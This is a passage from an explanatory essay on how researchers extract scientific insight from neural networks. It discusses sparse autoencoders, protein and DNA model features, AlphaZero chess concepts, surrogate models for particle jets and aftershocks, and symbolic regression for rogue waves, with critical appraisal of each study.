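   loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. The number *λ* sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Many recent versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features may be active.

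In a small example, a layer has two units and the activation vector *x* = (3, 4). The dictionary has three directions, *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1) and *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with *b* = 0 and *λ* = 0.1.

| Active features | Rebuilt vector | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| *z*₁ = 3 | (3, 0) | 16 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| *z*₁ = 3, *z*₂ = 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
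| *z*₃ = 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows both rebuild the vector perfectly, but using *d*₃ alone has a lower penalty. If the network really represents one feature in that direction, the sparse autoencoder has found it. But the network might instead use *d*₁ and *d*₂ for two separate things that happened to occur together in this input. If they often do, training can create a merged feature just to lower the penalty, because the loss doesn't depend on what the network does with the vector afterwards.

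Experiments with planted features show that sparse autoencoders can miss almost all of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers by adding together, on average, 20 out of 3,200 known directions. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, a type called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, and one found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200, although the reconstructions from all three still accounted for about 67% of the variation in the vectors.

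In a more realistic version of the experiment, some directions were much more common than others. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the other types recovered 7–9%, and nearly all of the recovered directions were among the most common. Under the experiment's settings, the most common 8% of directions each occur in roughly 3% or more of the vectors. Sudden cardiac death was much rarer than that in the Swedish ECGs. A warning sign may be more common than the deaths it precedes, but a sparse autoencoder is still likely to miss some signs of rare events.

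### Features of proteins that no database describes

To name a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, look for something those inputs share, and test the resulting description on inputs they have not yet looked at. In biology, they can also compare the features with databases of known structures and functions.

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) did this for a small version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences much as a language model is trained on text. Researchers build classifiers of new phenomena on top of ESM-2, though it isn't one itself. Simon and Zou expanded each layer's 320 units into more than 10,000 features and compared these with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 features clearly matched an annotation, while at most 46 of the original units did. The features covered up to 143 kinds of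 annotation, and the units covered only 15.

Whether a feature matches an annotation depends on how researchers score the match. One feature was active at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a protein region that cuts and rejoins DNA. Every position it marked was correct, but the domain is hundreds of positions long, so the feature covered only 1.1% of the annotated positions. By a standard score, it would have looked nearly useless. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature marked any part of it, which raised the coverage to 100%.

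Even with this more generous rule, Swiss-Prot annotations described fewer than 20% of the features across layers. For the rest, the team showed a language model 40 proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with their Swiss-Prot data, and asked it to describe the feature. The language model then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72.

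This is a good test of whether a description picks out the right proteins. It doesn't overcome Räz's objection, because two descriptions with different meanings can pick out the same proteins. The language model was also given the database entries when it wrote its descriptions, so it would tend to describe an unfamiliar pattern in familiar terms.

Most of the undescribed features are probably not discoveries. One group of three had no Swiss-Prot label but responded to glycosyltransferases, well-known enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. The databases are also incomplete because building them is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a leading collection of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 entries in 2025. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language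 model features*, therefore check features against more than 20 sources of annotation and compare the local structure of the proteins that activate them. A feature that still has no match is a better candidate for something new.

Genome models have produced similar results. A sparse autoencoder applied to Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA from many kinds of organisms, found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial chromosomes. Biologists could name these features because they already knew about the boundaries and the viral insertions.

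An unnamed feature is more informative when it helps to predict something measurable. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat predictive protein features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models* adapted a protein model to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their shape. Some of the features associated with high stability corresponded to known causes, such as disulfide bonds, which tie parts of the molecule together. Others pointed to particular amino acids that nobody had linked with stability. Experts still had to interpret each feature by hand, but even without an interpretation, a laboratory could replace one of these amino acids and measure whether the nanobody became less stable.

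### Teaching chess concepts without naming them

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried to pass on a network's concepts without putting them into words. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Its network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

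They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The search produced a preferred line of play and several inferior ones from each position. The team then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activation space that separated the preferred line from the inferior ones. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activation vectors at the same step of the preferred line and an inferior line, then *v* · *z*⁺ should be higher than *v* · *z*⁻ at every step. (The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, *v* · *z*⁺ should be lower. Of the directions that satisfied all these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, for the same reason that a sparse autoencoder penalises activity.

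This produced many directions, including some that fitted only one position. To remove the useless ones, the team tested whether each concept could be taught. They found other positions in which the same direction separated good play from bad, and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move there. If the concept was useful, this student should improve on the remaining positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

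Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more when tested on random positions, so the concept's positions may have taught some general chess skill along with the concept.

The team then tested whether each concept was novel by trying to rebuild its direction from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing this test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters' play, as the network represents both. A human player could still understand a concept that rarely comes up in human games.

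Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
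| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these results. The improvement is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported error suggests.

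It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. He may have learned this specific idea, or he may have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think such experienced players are less prone to it. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to distinguish the two, but only the student networks had one.

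Of these examples, the study still comes closest to conveying a concept without a name. Someone can learn from examples and apply what they learned to new cases, even if, as Räz argues, the examples leave the meaning open. This is easier to test in chess, because AlphaZero can supply a strong move for any position. A radiologist who learned to recognise a marker from a network's strongest examples might have to wait years to find out which patients developed cancer.

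### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported using a sparse autoencoder to find a new kind of biomarker. The details below come from Goodfire's own account, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, and both companies have an interest in the result.

Prima Mente trained its 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, on human DNA sequences, including the positions of methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Some of the training data came from cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activation vectors to detect Alzheimer's disease. It used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.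 The patients and the healthy controls were similar in age and sex.

The researchers expected methylation to matter most because earlier work had linked it with the disease. They first trained simple models to read known properties from the activation vectors, and these models easily recovered both methylation and fragment length. That didn't show which of them the classifier used, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and used gradients to measure how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

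Biologists already knew that fragment length carries information about cells. DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between them, so many fragments are about 167 base pairs long. Cancer researchers use fragment lengths to look for tumours. As with the sound of laboratory earthquakes, researchers knew about the quantity but had not linked it to the outcome.

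To test the link, the team built a classifier that people could read. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They ran feature selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90 of them. They then used these 11 to predict the diagnosis with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The logistic regression is a surrogate model only in a loose sense, since it learned from the diagnoses and not from Pleiades' predictions.

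On 25 people from a second group, called OPTIMA, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.78. Classifiers built the same way from methylation or from the cell types the fragments came from reached 0.55 and 0.54, and a combination of all three kinds of feature reached 0.84. These estimates are very uncertain because the group was so small. The 95% interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. Goodfire describes fragment length as generalising better than the older markers. This may be right, but the intervals overlap too much to establish it.

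The way staff handled the blood could also explain the signal. If a tube stands too long before someone separates the plasma, white blood cells can burst and release long pieces of DNA into the plasma. If patients gave blood at a busy clinic and controls gave it at a research visit, their fragment lengths could differ for reasons unrelated to the brain, and the classifier would then be using a shortcut.

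Three parts of the study are some evidence against this explanation. The team converted each person's measurements into ranks across the regions, which would remove a change that affected all regions equally, but not one that affected some regions more than others. The result also held in the second group, so a handling difference would have had to separate patients from controls in a similar way there too. And the final classifier had an AUC of only 0.51 on Parkinson's disease data, so it doesn't seem to detect neurological illness in general. This last test is only weak evidence about blood handling, because the Parkinson's samples could have had a different handling problem or none.

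Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be predictive because it "correlates with confounders", and reports that validation in larger groups is under way. Researchers could test the handling explanation directly and fairly cheaply by drawing several tubes of blood from the same person, leaving them standing for different lengths of time, and checking whether the 11 features change. If the features barely changed, handling delays would be an unlikely explanation. If they changed by as much as the difference between patients and controls, the team would need new samples that were all handled the same way.

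### A case with a known answer

In the Alzheimer's study, nobody can look up what the features should have been. Nuclear physics offers a useful comparison because much of the answer is known. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. One of these properties was the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have long approximated it with a formula of the form

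binding energy ≈ volume − surface − repulsion between protons − imbalance between protons and neutrons ± pairing

Each word stands for a simple function of the numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term, for instance, adds binding energy for nuclei with even numbers of both. The researchers reduced the networks' internal activity to its main directions of variation and found patterns that resembled parts of this theory, although nobody had given the networks the theory.

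This shows that training a network to predict accurately can lead it to represent quantities that physicists consider fundamental, and that researchers can find them there. But the team knew the formula and could check each pattern against its terms. The researchers who recognised a pendulum's damping in SciNet had the same advantage. To better estimate how this would work on a new phenomenon, researchers could give the same network activity to people who don't know the theory and see how much of the formula they recover.

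### The same features in networks with random weights

A serious objection to these methods is that people can find sensible-looking features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the check that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied to heatmaps. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activity of copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, and used the description to identify where the feature was active in other texts. Descriptions of features from the trained and random models did about equally well on this test, especially for the larger models.

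This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. The activation vectors for the word "river" still differ consistently from those for other words, so a sparse autoencoder can find a "river" feature. When Heap and colleagues gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, the descriptions worked little better than chance. They also found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific word fragments. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high score for describability is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder found something learned, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

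Other comparisons do separate trained from random networks. *SAEBench* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders on a trained and an untrained language model. Those from the trained model did significantly better on most tests that use labelled concepts, partly because such concepts are easier to read from a trained model in the first place. In the protein study, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the analysis. Hundreds of the resulting features matched single amino acids, which are the letters of the input, but none matched a biological concept in Swiss-Prot.

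The protein result is the most convincing answer to the objection, because binding sites and functional domains are not written into the sequence as amino acids are. But most of the tests that separate the two kinds of network depend on labelled concepts, so they can show that a sparse autoencoder generally finds learned features in a protein model, but not that a particular unlabelled feature was learned. Researchers looking for something the network has learned could check whether a similar feature appears in copies of the network with random weights, and discard the feature if it does.

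Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary directions started out random and could move only a limited distance during training. This version scored close to a normal sparse autoencoder on all four standard measures, including how well descriptions of its features worked (0.88 against 0.90) and how well it could be used to edit one fact in the model without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that good scores on these measures don't prove that a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features, and stress that they are criticising the measures, not the method.

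However, this version is less random than it sounds. The rule was that each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Write *r* for the random starting direction and *u* for any useful direction at a right angle to it, both of length 1. Training can then reach

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

which has a similarity of 0.6 with *u*. The main experiments used activation vectors with 2,304 entries, and two random directions in such a space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So the directions could still learn a great deal, and the encoder could learn freely. When the team froze the directions completely, the scores for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation that the reconstruction accounted for fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of sparse autoencoder. But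 on a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept such as a person's profession, completely frozen directions matched the normal ones at 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

A comparison with random weights would probably not have changed the Alzheimer's result much. The length of a DNA fragment is a simple property of the input, like the identity of an amino acid, so a sparse autoencoder might find it in an untrained copy of Pleiades too. That would mean Pleiades did not need training to represent fragment length, but the lengths measured in the blood samples would still separate patients from controls just as well.

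## Translating the network's strategy into known or simple quantities

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features, which researchers then have to interpret. They can also start from quantities they already understand and test how much of the network's predictive success those quantities reproduce. If a short formula predicts as well as the network, there may be little left to explain. If the network does better, the difference gives some idea of how much the formula is missing.

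Researchers fit a surrogate model to the network's predictions to learn what the network does, or to the real outcomes to learn whether the problem requires a black box at all, as Goodfire and Prima Mente did with DNA fragment lengths.

Researchers need a sensible measure of how well a surrogate agrees with the network, because a simple count of matching answers can be useless for rare events. The network that predicts sudden cardiac death classed 2.2% of Swedish ECGs as high risk, so a surrogate that called every ECG low risk would agree with it 97.8% of the time.

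### Comparing how two models rank the same cases

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, avoid this problem by comparing rankings. They work in particle physics, where the events that researchers are looking for are called signal and everything else is background. AUC depends on how a classifier ranks signal–background pairs. Average decision ordering, or ADO, uses the same pairs to compare two functions *f* and *g*:

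ADO(*f*, *g*) = share of signal–background pairs that *f* and *g* put in the same order

Here is an example with three events of each kind:

| Event | Black box's score | Simple quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Signal 2 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Signal 3 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Background 1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Background 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Background 3 | 0.1 | 1 |

There are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. Both columns wrongly put Signal 3 below Background 1, but this counts as agreement because both order the pair the same way. They differ only on Signal 2 and Background 1, so they agree on 8 of 9 pairs and the ADO is 0.89.

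The black box's AUC is also 8/9, because it makes one mistake. Another classifier that made one mistake on a different pair would have the same AUC, but its ADO with the black box would be only 7/9. So ADO can distinguish two models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

An ADO of 1 means the two functions rank every pair identically, and 0.5 means their rankings are unrelated. A quantity that reverses every pair is as informative as one that matches every pair, so the team subtracts any value below 0.5 from 1.

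### Searching for the missing quantity

Faucett and colleagues tried this on jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced when protons collide. A fast-moving W boson can decay into two quarks whose sprays merge into one jet with two clumps of energy. A jet from a single quark or gluon usually has one clump. The team trained networks to tell the two kinds apart, using five million simulated collisions, half with each kind of jet. A network given images of the energy in each jet had an AUC of 0.9531. A smaller network given six quantities physicists already used, including the jet's mass, reached 0.9504. The gap of 0.0027 is small but about nine times its estimated uncertainty.

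To find out what the six quantities lacked, the team assembled 7,545 candidates called energy flow polynomials. Each one multiplies the energies at several points in the jet by the angles between them, then adds up the results over all such groups of points. The search works as follows:

1. Collect the pairs that the black box and the current quantities rank differently.
2. On those pairs alone, calculate the ADO between the black box and each candidate.
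3. Add the candidate with the highest ADO and retrain the small network.
4. Repeat until the small network is close enough to the black box.

In the example above, the first step leaves a single pair, and the search is for a quantity that ranks Signal 2 above Background 1.

With real jets, one round closed nearly all of the gap. The best candidate had an ADO of 0.6207 on the disputed pairs and raised the small network's AUC to 0.9528. This candidate gives extra weight to high-energy particles and measures how far a jet departs from a two-clump shape. Physicists had not previously considered this class of quantities for recognising W bosons.

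But the third candidate on the list was the number of particles in the jet, which physicists have long known about. Its ADO was 0.6205, and it raised the AUC to 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that much the same improvement can come from either describing the W boson's two clumps more precisely or getting better at recognising jets from quarks and gluons, for which particle counts are useful. This is another case of non-uniqueness, and it is unclear whether the six quantities lacked something new or just something familiar that nobody had included.

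The new quantity also left the overall ADO at 0.971, although the AUC went up. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let *a* be the share of pairs that only the black box ranks correctly, and *b* the share that only the small network ranks correctly. Before the search,

*a* + *b* = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029

*a* − *b* = 0.9531 − 0.9504 = 0.0027

so *a* is about 1.6% and *b* about 1.3%. After the search, both are about 1.5%. The small network now makes almost exactly as many mistakes as the black box, but many of them are different mistakes. It could replace the black box in an experiment without being a full account of how the black box works. Even a network with 488 readable inputs, which was slightly more accurate than the black box, had an ADO of only 0.978. To judge whether that is low, we would need to know how often two black boxes of the same design disagree when they start from different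 random weights.

The team also ran the search starting with only the jet's mass and momentum. After seven rounds, the AUC was again 0.9528. When they picked the pairs using the true labels instead of the black box, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some background jets look so much like W bosons that no classifier can rank them correctly, and picking by label kept pairs with those jets in the search. A good black box also gets most of those pairs wrong, so a search that follows it doesn't try to correct them. A black box can therefore help researchers find simple quantities even if they don't use it afterwards.

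The search adds one quantity at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together. It can also miss ratios of candidate quantities unless someone includes those ratios as candidates.

### Forcing a network through a few variables

Some researchers build the simplification into the network itself. Lucie-Smith and her team did this for halos, the large clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, as they describe in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles* (2022). They wanted to know what determines a halo's density profile, meaning how its density changes from the centre outwards. An encoder takes in the three-dimensional distribution of matter and reduces it to a few numbers. A decoder receives those numbers and a distance *r*, and predicts the density at that distance. Everything the network uses to predict the profile has to pass through this bottleneck.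 (The output is again a number instead of a class.)

The number of variables is itself informative. Astronomers usually describe dark matter halos with the Navarro–Frenk–White profile, a formula with two adjustable parameters. According to the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics' *Explaining the density profiles of dark matter halos with neural networks*, the network needed three variables to describe halos out to their edges, where the formula isn't valid. Two resembled the formula's parameters, and the third described the shape of the outskirts.

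To interpret the variables, Lucie-Smith (2023), in *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, compared them with each halo's history using mutual information. This measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = sum over all *x* and *y* of *p*(*x*, *y*) log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

The mutual information of two variables is zero if they are independent, and unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships. Suppose *x* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and *y* = *x*². The correlation is zero, because *y* is as high at −1 as at 1. But *x* determines *y* completely, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Estimating mutual information from a limited sample is harder. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) used the halo variables as one of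 its test cases.

The variable for the inner shape carried information about how early the halo had formed, a link astronomers already knew. The variable for the outer shape was related to how fast the halo had recently gained mass. The network had received only the halos' final state, so the second link was a clue to how the outskirts form.

The link is still only statistical, and a different aspect of a halo's history might explain it better. The method also explains a network that Lucie-Smith's team designed to be readable. Researchers who already have an accurate black box would have to train a new network with a bottleneck, and that network might predict differently.

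### Turning a network into an equation

Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead of fitting the coefficients of one chosen in advance. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes two main approaches. Genetic programming starts with many random formulas, keeps the best, and changes and recombines them over many generations. Sparse regression starts with a library of possible terms and selects the fewest that fit the data. Both give up a little accuracy for a shorter formula. Vinuesa and colleagues report that sparse regression has produced new equations for turbulence, plasmas and other systems, although noisy data make it harder to use.

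Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023) applied the method to rogue waves in *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*. A rogue wave is more than twice the significant wave height, which is roughly the average height of the larger waves around it. They trained 24 networks to predict the probability of a rogue wave from different sets of quantities that describe the sea, such as steepness and depth. Their records came from 158 buoys, mostly off the coasts of the United States, and included over 100,000 rogue waves.

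They didn't simply choose the most accurate network, because it might have relied on correlations that hold only in some conditions. Their check rests on the idea that if a model has learned the true causes, training it again in different conditions should give the same rule. They divided the validation data into 14 overlapping subsets, including summer, winter, deep water and shallow water, and retrained each network on each subset. If *P* is the original network's prediction and *P*ₖ is the prediction after retraining on subset *k*, the error for that subset is

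*E*ₖ = √ average of (logit *P*ₖ − logit *P*)²

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The more complex networks generally predicted better but changed more when retrained. The team chose a compromise that uses five quantities and is among the five most accurate networks on new buoys.

Genetic programming then reduced this network to an equation for the probability *P* of a rogue wave:

*P* = exp(−12 + 3.8*r* − ½ log *σ* + 66*ε*² − √*ε* − 0.23*ε* / (*Ds*))

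Here *r* is the correlation between the heights of crests and the depths of neighbouring troughs, *σ* is the spread of wave directions in radians, *ε* is the steepness, *D* is the water depth relative to the wavelength, and *s* describes the range of wave frequencies.

| Term | Interpretation by Häfner and colleagues |
|---|---|
| −12 + 3.8*r* | close to an existing theory |
| −½ log *σ* | more risk when waves travel in similar directions, with no matching term in existing theory |
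| 66*ε*² | interactions between steep waves |
| −√*ε* | wave breaking, or an artefact of the sensor |
| −0.23*ε* / (*Ds*) | shallow-water effects, possibly incomplete |

The first row matches the theory, which gives the logarithm of the probability as −16/(1 + *r*). When *r* is close to 1, this is approximately −8 + 4(*r* − 1), or −12 + 4*r*. The equation also agrees closely with the network. For one sea state with unusually high risk, both give a probability of 3.3 in 10,000.

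The equation predicted better than the four existing theoretical models on buoys held out from training, in every type of sea except one found in shallow water. The network was slightly better than the equation in every type of sea.

The equation reflects Häfner and colleagues' choices as well as the data. They allowed only operations that would produce formulas similar to existing theory, and they picked the final equation by hand, requiring all five quantities and at least two terms with steepness. The data also don't determine the equation's exact form. The term with log *σ* would predict infinite risk if all waves travelled in exactly the same direction, so the team suggests replacing it with (1 − *σ*)/(1 + *σ*), which differs by only about 5% over the range they consider. The two formulas would give very different answers if all waves travelled in the same direction, but no seas in the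 data come close to that.

The stability check can also miss errors that all the buoys share. If they all distort steep waves in the same way, the distortion will be present in summer and winter, in deep and shallow water, and a model that relies on it will look stable. Because the inputs came from existing theories of how rogue waves form, the study could find a new way to combine these quantities, but not a quantity that nobody had thought of.

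### The dispute over aftershocks

A public argument about simple surrogates began with a network that predicts where aftershocks will occur. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, divided the ground around 118 large earthquakes into cubes 5 km wide. They labelled each cube by whether it had contained an aftershock, in most cases during the following year. The inputs for each cube came from the change in stress that the earthquake had caused there, calculated from a model of how the fault had slipped. This change consists of six numbers, and the network received the absolute value of each number and the negative of that absolute value.

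The network had an AUC of 0.849 on earthquakes kept out of training, compared with 0.583 for the usual criterion, Coulomb stress. This criterion estimates whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping. Neither was precise enough for practical warnings, since aftershocks occurred in only 6% of the cubes the network flagged and 3% of those Coulomb stress flagged.

To explain the network, DeVries and colleagues applied it to an idealised earthquake on a straight fault and compared its map of predicted aftershocks with 40 known measures. Three of them each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the map: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion from engineering, and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress changes. They concluded that the network had led them to physical quantities that may control how earthquakes trigger one another.

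The 98% match can't show which of the three measures matters, because any two that match the network's map this well must have a correlation of at least 0.96 with each other on that fault.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019) argued in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* that the problem had never needed a deep network. They replaced the original network, which had 13,451 adjustable parameters, with a two-parameter logistic regression that used one input, such as the sum of the absolute stress changes, and got an AUC of 0.85. They added that DeVries and her co-authors had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for the same stress measures in 2017, before building the network.

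The match was predictable from figures that DeVries and colleagues had already published. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cubes, and a logistic regression with one input ranks them exactly as that input does (or in reverse). Its AUC therefore has to equal that of the stress measure alone, which their paper gave as 0.847 for both maximum shear stress and the von Mises criterion.

The other model in the comment is more interesting. It doesn't use stress at all, only the distance *r* from the cube to the part of the fault that broke and the average slip *d* of the fault. Its AUC was 0.86, slightly better than the network's. With the coefficients that Mignan and Broccardo report, the model comes very close to

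odds of an aftershock ∝ √*d* / *r*

so a cube ten times further away has about a tenth of the odds. In a longer account, Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, points out that seismologists have long known that aftershocks become rarer with distance. He also suspects that Coulomb stress did badly because of how DeVries and colleagues calculated it, and that it might reach about 0.85 if the calculation assumed that the earthquake had relieved all the regional stress. He calls this speculation. If he is right, the network's advantage came largely from a weak opponent.

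The data scientist Shah (2019) made a different complaint in *Stand Up for Best Practices*. He accused the paper of data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes the results look too good. He had noticed that the network scored higher on the test data than on its training data, which is unusual. His reanalysis, *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, got similar results from 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million and described a possible leak in how the team had divided the earthquakes.

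*Nature* declined to correct the paper on the grounds that the team was mainly interested in understanding the natural world, not in designing the algorithm. DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade rejected the complaint more bluntly. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) reports that they told *Nature* they were earthquake scientists who had wanted to learn about aftershock patterns and had "accomplished this goal."

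Leakage is unlikely to account for the main result. Maximum shear stress has no trained parameters, so it can't benefit from a leak, and it still scored 0.847 on the test data. DeVries and colleagues also put each earthquake entirely in either the training set or the test set, although nearby earthquakes in different sets could still share some aftershocks. The high test score could also be luck. The network's AUC was 0.765 for an earthquake in Taiwan and 0.956 for one in Kobe, so a few easy earthquakes in the test set would raise the average. DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis with only one slip model per earthquake and got similar results. The network needed very little data, which fits the view that the pattern was simple.

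When Nature published Mignan and Broccardo's comment in October 2019, Meade correctly replied that the network's agreement with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". The original paper had compared the network with simple measures and found that they matched. The network therefore added almost no accuracy over measures that the same team had tested a year earlier. At most, it identified those measures again without being given them.

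### What a match can hide

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The network received only stress changes, so its output is a function of stress. Distance to the fault, also among the team's 40 measures, matched the network's map less well than the three stress measures did. Stress is therefore the better explanation of what the network computes. But distance and slip predict the aftershocks at least as well, so the network's success is no evidence that stress determines where they occur. Because stress changes fade with distance, either could be a proxy for the other.

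A surrogate can match a black box in this way whenever its quantity correlates with the one the black box uses. As with the drapes and the bed, only cases where the two quantities diverge can show which one the black box uses. For aftershocks, these would be places close to the fault where the stress hardly changed, or distant places where it changed a lot.

### What a remainder can mean

When known quantities reproduce only some of the network's success, the unexplained part may be the interesting one. Vinuesa and colleagues mention Galileo's law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance and is therefore inaccurate for many real objects. Once physicists had this simple law, they could study what it left out and account for it. In the heart study, the slur leaves most of the network's success unexplained.

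But a black box can also beat a simple model for reasons unrelated to new science. It may use a shortcut that the simple model can't represent, or combine known quantities in a way the simple model doesn't allow. Researchers can check the second possibility by training a flexible network on the known quantities alone, as Faucett and colleagues did. If that network matches the black box, the simple model lacked a combination of known quantities, not a new quantity.

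Errors in the analysis are another common reason that a complex model appears to beat a simple one. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined 12 papers on predicting civil war whose code and data were available. Four of them claimed that machine learning did better than logistic regression, and exactly those four had leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected earlier reviews and found that leakage affected 294 papers in 17 fields. So researchers should check for leakage before treating a complex model's clear advantage as a discovery.

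Even a genuine remainder can be mostly noise. In the jet study, the black box and the six known quantities ranked 2.9% of pairs differently. Based on the shares calculated earlier, the black box ranked about 55 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and the six quantities ranked the other 45 correctly. A physicist who looked through these pairs one by one for signs of something new would find the black box's ranking little better than a coin toss. The information is in the five correct rankings per 100 beyond what chance would give, and this surplus is detectable only across a great many pairs. The jet study had millions of simulated jets, whereas the Taiwanese registry in the heart study had only 96 patients with a cardiac arrest, so a surplus of that size would be very hard to tell from chance there.

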